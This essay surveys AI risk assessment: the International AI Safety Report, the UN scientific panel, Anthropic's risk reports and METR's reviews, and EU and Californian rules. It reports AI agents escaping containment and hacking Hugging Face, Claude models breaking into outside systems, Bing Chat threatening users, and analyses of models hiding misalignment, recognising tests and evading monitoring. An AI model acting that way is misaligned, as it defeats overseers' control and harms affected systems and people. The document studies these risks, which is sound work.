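How the methods are arranged matters more to a funder than the number of pages. Bengio and colleagues list them alphabetically, so acceptable use policies come before access controls. They describe the weaknesses of many methods but don't rank them by how much harm each prevents for a given cost. With so little evidence from real use, any such ranking would be mostly guesswork.

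### What governments do with it

Governments have used the report as a briefing for their summits. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, repeated one of its main findings, that risk management still suffers from "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". The forewords are weak evidence of the report's influence, because Britain had commissioned it and India was about to host the summit where it would be presented.

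The summits also show that a shared summary can do little when a powerful government has other priorities. The report's first edition was ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. Bommasani recounts that US Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The US government's absence from the 2026 panel suggests that its interest has not grown since.

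The IPCC's influence on Britain's net-zero law would be hard to repeat for AI. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and, unlike the IPCC's work, has no date or number that ministers could put into a law. Legislators can use it to check whether a danger is real or whether a company's favourite safeguard has known flaws, but it doesn't specify the level of risk at which a company should have to stop.

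The report hasn't fulfilled one part of the 2023 plan for a panel. Suleyman and colleagues hoped that companies would tell a trusted body things they wouldn't tell the public. Companies review the drafts, but Bengio and colleagues still complain that developers keep much of what they know about training data, internal tests and safety problems to themselves. The report's writers have no power to demand this information.

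Like the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report does no research of its own, so it cannot fill the gaps it identifies. The uplift studies it calls for are expensive, and researchers who make them realistic may break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Most studies therefore test people on harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. When the 2026 edition went to press, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, had helped pay for another such study but had not reported the results. Governments could pay for independent studies and give researchers legal permission to do them. Unless they do, a third edition will have to rely heavily on evidence from the companies whose models it assesses.

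## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

All 193 members of the United Nations (UN) had a say in setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an assessment body, whereas only 29 countries nominated advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to create the panel. The UN General Assembly set out its rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

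The panel's job is to summarise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), it does no research of its own and isn't supposed to recommend policies. It must publish one report a year, and it can add shorter "thematic briefs" whenever it sees a need. Governments kept military uses of AI out of its remit.

The panel's 40 experts serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The UN Secretary-General invites applications and proposes 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees can't serve. Candidates and members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their judgement, but the resolution doesn't bar people who have such interests.

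Governments gave the panel no budget of its own. UN offices supply its staff "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss how to manage AI. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue both the panel and the Dialogue in the session that begins in September 2027, about halfway through the members' terms.

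### The vote on the members

The Secretary-General picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applications, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. They come from 37 countries, eight of them African. China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

No member state had requested a vote on the founding resolution, but in February 2026 the United States requested one on the list of members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, cast by the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states do not appear in the count.

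The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States also said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The worry about authority seems misplaced, because the panel can't make or recommend rules. The complaint about selection is more reasonable, since UN offices did the screening and delegates could only vote on the list as a whole. The single vote was also a problem for Ukraine, which supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

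American opposition doesn't keep American scientists off the panel, but it could make the panel's work harder. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the General Assembly gave the panel no power to demand information from them. A supportive American government could at least encourage them to cooperate.

### How much say governments should have

Before the UN settled the panel's design, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argued that no single organisation could do everything people wanted from an assessment. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and may weaken the report. A report limited to the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that are more afraid of missing the benefits, but a broader one would give delegates more to disagree about.

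The paper, which came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford researchers, therefore recommended two reports. The UN would run a broad process in which governments and scientists wrote the text together over several years, much as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists at another organisation would continue the yearly report on advanced AI that Britain had started. Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible hosts for the yearly report, but the network of national AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was too exclusive, and the International Science Council lacked secure funding.

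*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a single, faster UN process in which no government had a veto. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write a yearly report, and a council of 40 states would vote on it. Any council member could add a footnote recording its disagreement, but changing the text or approving the report would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 took part. Fourteen states could therefore still block a report, whereas one determined delegation can hold up a sentence at the IPCC.

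Countries divided largely by wealth in the negotiations. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link through which they could guide the panel's administration, and they wanted more influence over who served on it. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke sees a dilemma, because scientists lose credibility if governments interfere too much, but governments may ignore scientists who work in complete isolation from them.

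| | Pouget and colleagues on the UN's role | Morse and colleagues | What the UN created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | Scientists and governments together | Independent experts | 40 experts |
| Governments' power over the text | Approval, as at the IPCC | Two-thirds of a 40-state council can change it | None |
| Time between main reports | Several years | One year | One year |
| Who does the fast technical work | A separate organisation | The panel's working groups | The panel, through its briefs |

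The UN created roughly the kind of panel that Pouget and colleagues had advised against, one led purely by scientists. They had warned that such a panel under the UN could dilute the material on risk and give up the UN's main advantage, the involvement of governments. Keeping governments away from the text also failed to satisfy the United States.

The resolution also leaves out how the panel should work. At the IPCC, member governments meet to set the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Oweke says governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague text to get it started. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements.

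### The preliminary report

The new members first met in March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says it worked on the text for three months, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. If each member gave a fifth of their working time, that comes to two person-years, compared with about 25 for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Some of the haste is visible in the reference list, where several works appear twice among the 386 entries, including the International AI Safety Report.

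The report first sets out its main findings and then goes through seven subjects, which take up 18 of its 58 pages.

| Subject | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| AI science and likely progress | 4 |
| Uses in science, health, education and agriculture | 2 |
| The economy | 1 |
| Security, systems and the environment | 3 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 |
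| Management, governance and reliability | 3 |

This division supports the warning about dilution. The panel covers security and the environment together in three pages, while the International AI Safety Report has seven pages on biological and chemical weapons alone. The ban on military subjects widens the gap, because the panel interprets the ban as including the misuse of chemical and biological technology where that concerns the military domain.

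The panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. On a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, choose most of the results that governments see, and decide for themselves how much risk is too much. The panel warns in its summary that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks may lead to catastrophe, but it doesn't say how likely that is.

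The panel has more to add on how unevenly AI is spread around the world. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. AI's effects on jobs may also differ between countries. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while a Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so some of the difference could come from who the researchers studied.

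Some of this analysis could directly improve a safeguard. Models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English, and a scam in East Africa might use a local language and a mobile payment service. A filter tested only on English-language bank fraud could miss it. The funder with ten researchers might learn from this that she should fund tests of an existing filter in Swahili before funding a new one.

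The panel takes the same practical approach to benefits. An AI system has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It prevented blindness because clinics could already treat the people it identified, so a country that bought only the software couldn't expect the same result.

### A brief in two months

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about a security breach that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. (An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.) The brief came two months after the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which is dated 21 July. Governments would otherwise have had to wait for the panel's next yearly report, in May 2027.

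The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's press release on the brief, defines "loss of control" as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had warned that this could happen if an agent had a goal its developers didn't intend, was capable of pursuing it, and worked in an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that all three conditions were present together in a real system, and that stopping the agents this time doesn't show that people can control more capable ones.

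The panel offers two explanations, which call for different mitigation. One is neglect of basic security practices, together with safeguards that are falling behind what AI can do. Companies already know how to fix most of that. The other, more serious, is that current training methods can give agents unintended goals, so that they break safety rules on purpose and hide what they do. In that case, better security would help for a while, but safeguards might fail once agents understood them well enough to plan around them. The panel does not estimate how much each explanation contributed.

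The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Both positions are sensible, since one incident can show that the three conditions can occur together but not how often they will. The press release's added claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is less careful, because that is a lot to conclude from one case, even with other research behind it.

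Two months is very fast for an international body, but it was too slow to guide the immediate response. The OECD's entry already reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face had strengthened their safeguards. The brief is more useful to other developers and to governments deciding what to require of them. It cites practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents, letting outsiders investigate and using several layers of protection. It also notes that these may not be enough for more capable agents.

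This speed means less checking. Oweke had noted in June that the panel's briefs would get less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports. That seems acceptable for a brief about one incident, as long as the panel returns to the subject in a yearly report and corrects any errors.

### Doubts about independence

Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' interests before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as having a member step aside from a decision. He cites this as an example of managing conflicts of interest well.

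Outsiders still can't judge how well those measures work. The panel's preliminary report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as the panel's donors. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* criticises the report for not giving the amounts or explaining how the panel manages members' interests and decides what to write when they disagree. The report claims only "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell which findings were disputed. Tech Policy Press also asked whether governments filter the text. The panel's September press release partly answers this by stating that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

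Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Morse and colleagues would have kept such people off the committee that writes the report. But those members know things about current models that academics may not, and the panel's conclusions were still critical of OpenAI.

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) says he thinks warnings about catastrophic AI work as free advertising for the industry. This argument is hard to test, since mild findings and alarming ones would both count as signs of industry influence. His criticism of the panel's definition of AI is stronger. The definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention the people who build them, whereas the OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio fears that governments will copy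 this omission into policy. The preliminary report does discuss companies' responsibility elsewhere, including the fact that private firms decide on safeguards and release, but legislators often borrow a definition without the surrounding text.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a proposed Global AI Fund would not solve the concentration of power that the panel describes. The panel wrote only that the fund "may help", but the Secretary-General proposed the fund and chose the panel's members. Because the panel isn't supposed to recommend policies, it would have done better to compare the fund with other options or leave it out.

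### What the panel adds to the International AI Safety Report

The UN panel does much of the same work as the International AI Safety Report. Both summarise existing research every year without recommending policies, and both conclude that companies hold most of the evidence. The panel cites the report for some of its main claims, including that AI's abilities are still growing and that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

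Bengio also links them personally. According to Kahl, Bengio sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI law and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Sharing experts probably saves time, and Pouget and colleagues had recommended it as a way to coordinate the two reports. But a minister who reads the same warning in both shouldn't treat the second as independent confirmation, because experts who misjudge a danger in one report will probably misjudge it in the other.

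The overlap may shrink without anyone planning it. Bengio's last documented term as chair of the International AI Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal. If the report stopped, governments would lose its more detailed assessment unless the panel covered advanced AI in much more depth than it does now.

The panel clearly adds a wider view. The preliminary report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Officials there need to know whether models work in their languages and whether safeguards developed abroad fit local crimes, and they won't learn much about either from a report focused on the most advanced systems.

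The panel might add more by getting countries to collect evidence. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University points out that nobody can tell whether AI policy is working without comparing the level of risk from year to year. She suggests that an existing observatory, such as the OECD's, could measure risk in many countries with the same indicators. Alternatively, each government could assess itself and report to the UN, as governments already do on epidemics.

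National figures would vary in quality, and some would arrive late or not at all. But if even 30 countries counted AI-assisted fraud in the same way, they would produce evidence that neither body has now and that a third summary of published research could not supply. This work would need funding, because the panel has only borrowed staff and voluntary donations. The panel's next yearly report is due at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, four months before the General Assembly begins the session in which it can decide whether the panel continues.

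## Company risk reports and their outside review

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both rely on evidence that AI companies choose to release. The companies know far more than they publish, because they can inspect a model's training and watch their own staff use it for months before customers get it. They now publish some of that knowledge in risk reports, in which a company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk acceptable. Anthropic's reports are the easiest to assess, since outsiders have reviewed them several times.

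In the first report, a trial run called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, "but not fully negligible", risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Two of their colleagues reviewed the report, as did METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR's reviewers saw an unredacted version, put written questions to Anthropic and interviewed its staff (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

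Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages and covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

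### Eight claims about misaligned models

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic thinks a catastrophe from such a model is more likely to start inside the company than with a customer. Its staff already make heavy use of an unreleased system called Model 2 to write software and generate training data, so a misaligned Model 2 would have many chances to interfere with Anthropic's work.

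Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims.

| Claim | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm unnoticed | 9 |
| 2. Known misalignment should do little harm | 3 |
| 3. Severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely | 12 |
| 4. Undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some situations should do little harm | 2 |
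| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | 10 |
| 6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in claim 3 | under 1 |
| 7. The company has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen | 2 |
| 8. The risk that somebody misaligned a model on purpose is low | under 1 |

For a catastrophe to happen, a model would need harmful aims and the ability to act on them without getting caught, and safeguards would have to fail to stop it. Claims 2 to 4 are mostly about the aims, claim 1 is about the ability, and claims 5 and 6 are about the safeguards. Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on all three lines of defence being strong, which is sensible when none of them is certain.

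Claim 3 gets the most space and rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a study of how the company trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. Anthropic considers each kind fairly weak alone. It rates severe hidden misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on any one kind, and as "very unlikely" based on all four together.

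Combining the four kinds of evidence this way works only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that each kind of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the model is aligned. If the four are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1%. If they all fail together, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance falls only to 25%. A shared flaw is quite plausible. If the tests miss well-hidden misalignment in today's models, they probably missed it in earlier models too, and the good record of those models would then be very weak evidence. Rasmussen's team had the same problem with safety systems that could fail together.

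Anthropic itself lists four limitations of the assessment. Its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and misalignment that appears only in some situations might be harder to find and do more damage than it expects. The company also had Claude write a review of the assessment, about two pages long. A favourable review from Claude shouldn't reassure readers, because a misaligned model would also have reason to approve.

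### Why METR agreed with the rating but not the argument

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's opinion of these claims. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't test the models or check the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

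The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train the models well. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

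So claim 1 supports most of the conclusion, yet Anthropic questions it in the first of its four limitations. It is also the claim most likely to stop being true as new models are released. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful hidden aims, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is then 0.05%. If the next model is just as likely to have harmful aims but has a 30% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1.5%, or 30 times as high, even with equally effective safeguards. METR's agreement in October is therefore some reassurance about the models of July 2026, but little about their successors.

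The internal version made one important difference, because its additional examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples can be reasonable, since they might help somebody evade the monitoring. But someone who read all 186 pages of the public version carefully would still have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

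METR has also twice reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research. In May, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, and its questions were too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because the model had by then been out for some time and nobody had publicly reported that it could automate research in any important field.

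The August edition got a similar reception. SiliconANGLE describes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress compared with before it began to help. Anthropic judged, with less confidence than before, that it hadn't reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

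| Review | What METR had | METR on the risk | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | February report and some non-public material | Very low | Evidence inadequate |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the August report | Low, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Internal version and extensive non-public data | Low | Warning threshold plausibly crossed |

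METR accepted the rating three times while finding fault with the reasoning. The May review suggests that this was due to later evidence rather than leniency. Once a model has been in use for months without a disaster, a reviewer has evidence that the company couldn't have had when it decided to use the model. That evidence comes too late for the people making the decision, who have the most use for a good analysis.

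### Who pays and who controls the evidence

Anthropic pays the people who write its risk reports and owns nearly all the data. An alarming conclusion might force the company to delay a model and would give its critics and regulators something to quote. Analysts who would rather not find a problem can, without lying, stop looking a little early or choose the more favourable interpretation of an ambiguous test result.

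Still, Anthropic has published much that makes it look bad. It lowered its own safety verdict, and the August report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, credits it in *Anthropic Risk Report* with alarming disclosures that it didn't have to make, including that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and, in one instance, had run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders can tell from this that the company releases some bad news, but not how much it withholds.

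The company can also miss things it wants to find. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. The first search had skipped a set of transcripts, and staff came across them only because they were gathering records METR had asked to see. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

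Outside access has gone much further since October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of what the company knows could help criminals or competitors, so it shows this information to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

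METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's lightweight October review, which was based on one document. Outsiders are therefore less able to check the better-informed review.

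Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had warned about this a month and a half earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in a company could form their own views, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Her last point, which applies to METR itself, is that a careful evaluator and a careless one can publish the same conclusion when most of the key evidence is missing.

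Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't act as a check at all because it has too few staff, too many personal connections, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would normally have to step aside from an audit.

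He is clearly right about authority. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners represent a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish or leave. The charge about independence is harder to judge. METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement, so money didn't compromise its independence, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR also didn't lose its access after its criticism in May, and by October it had far more. That might change if METR concluded that the risk was high, which hasn't happened yet.

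An outside organisation can also write the analysis itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Repeating it regularly would let readers compare companies, which they can't do when each one chooses its own questions. But placing six evaluators in each of the four companies would take 24 people, and McAleese counted only 31 at METR in 2025. A funder who wants more analysis of real models could pay for such evaluators, whose salaries then wouldn't depend on the companies they assess.

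None of the companies appears to have disclosed how many of its employees assess risks and how many build safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report lists four main authors and two internal reviewers, but dozens of others may have supplied the tests and data behind it. Olson's estimate of safety staff doesn't separate the two kinds of work either. The companies could resolve much of the uncertainty about how the field divides its effort by adding a line with both numbers to each risk report.

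### Safety cases

A company could also write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's risk report describes a group of models as they stood on one date, and the August edition came out a month after that date, when Model 2 was already in heavy use. A safety case written before a decision would be more likely to change it. But the company would still be judging its own product, and an outside check may not help much yet. Cotra thinks outside investigators would learn more by testing their own hypotheses about the danger than by trying to prove or disprove the safety case's claims.

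### What the law requires

Companies used to do all of this voluntarily, but two sets of rules now require the largest developers to analyse the risks of their models. The European Union's rules are the more detailed of the two.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

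Under the code a company has to do four things before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Model each risk, meaning work out the paths by which the model could lead to harm.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, using tests of the model and other evidence.
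4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, by criteria that the company wrote down in advance.

If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess it again, or hold the model back. All four steps are analysis, and Touzet and colleagues complained that most published estimates left out the second and third. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases. However, the company chooses the criteria in the fourth step, and the full results go to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't have to publish them.

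The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies in full to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it regular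 summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 calls for less analysis than the EU code. A company must describe how it assesses risk, but the law doesn't prescribe the steps or require an outside evaluator. Its maximum penalty is also much smaller, at $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $300 million.

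Neither set of rules fixes a level of risk at which a company has to stop, whereas the American aviation regulator does fix one for aircraft. A company can therefore comply by writing down a modest standard and meeting it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint of this kind about Anthropic by the advocate Nathan Calvin, along with the reply. Calvin objects that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Anthropic itself thinks a misaligned model would be most dangerous in internal use. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that the company had backed SB 53 when that was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the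 one that passed.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Mowshowitz also discusses a leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. It would replace significant parts of state law with national rules, and he doubts it would be clearly better than passing nothing.

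## The dispute over waiting for evidence

Legislators who want to set a risk level at which AI companies must stop could choose one now or wait until they know more. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of choice the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

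As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety rule would cost companies $50 million a year. It has a 50% chance of preventing $200 million of harm a year and a 50% chance of preventing none, and a study could show which is true. The table shows the expected net benefit over ten years.

| What the government does | Study takes two years | Study takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| Acts now and never revisits the rule | $500 million | $500 million |
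| Waits, then acts if the rule would work | $600 million | $450 million |
| Acts now, then repeals the rule if it is useless | $700 million | $650 million |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule if the study takes two years, but worse if it takes four. A rule the government can repeal does better than either, because it may prevent harm while the researchers are working. But if the rule had only a 20% chance of working, the government would do slightly better to wait for the two-year study ($240 million) than to act and repeal ($220 million). Someone who wants to wait therefore has to argue that the evidence will come soon, that a bad rule would be hard to remove, or that the rule probably wouldn't work.

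### Which evidence gets produced

A government that waits for evidence will get only the evidence that someone had the means and a reason to produce. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, and nobody outside the company had the records to write one.

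Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop insulting a group of people and then check that it has stopped, but it is much harder to detect whether the model still associates that group with worse jobs or traits. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that many tests of a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its capability. A disaster without precedent leaves no evidence beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

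Companies do much of the research themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Some of the most worrying results about biological weapons and misaligned models come from Anthropic, so company research doesn't always favour the companies. Gaps in the evidence are probably worse for harms that no company has a reason to study, such as scams in languages that few of its customers speak.

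### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway about the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each dispute, industry interests promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, and they told the public it was too soon to act.

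In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The next year a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Congress required a warning on cigarette packets, but it gave no federal agency broad power over tobacco products until 2009. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped organise the company's campaign of denial. He later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

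In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the scientific case on climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print this statement beside a 2024 letter in which Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and others opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. They blank out the subjects and invite readers to guess which is which.

An honest scientist and a lobbyist may ask for more evidence in the same words, so it is hard to tell whether a request is sincere or meant to cause delay. The history in *Merchants of Doubt* therefore proves little about AI. The book also covers only dangers that turned out to be real. A fair test of waiting for evidence would include cases where officials waited and the alarm proved false, which historians have less reason to write about.

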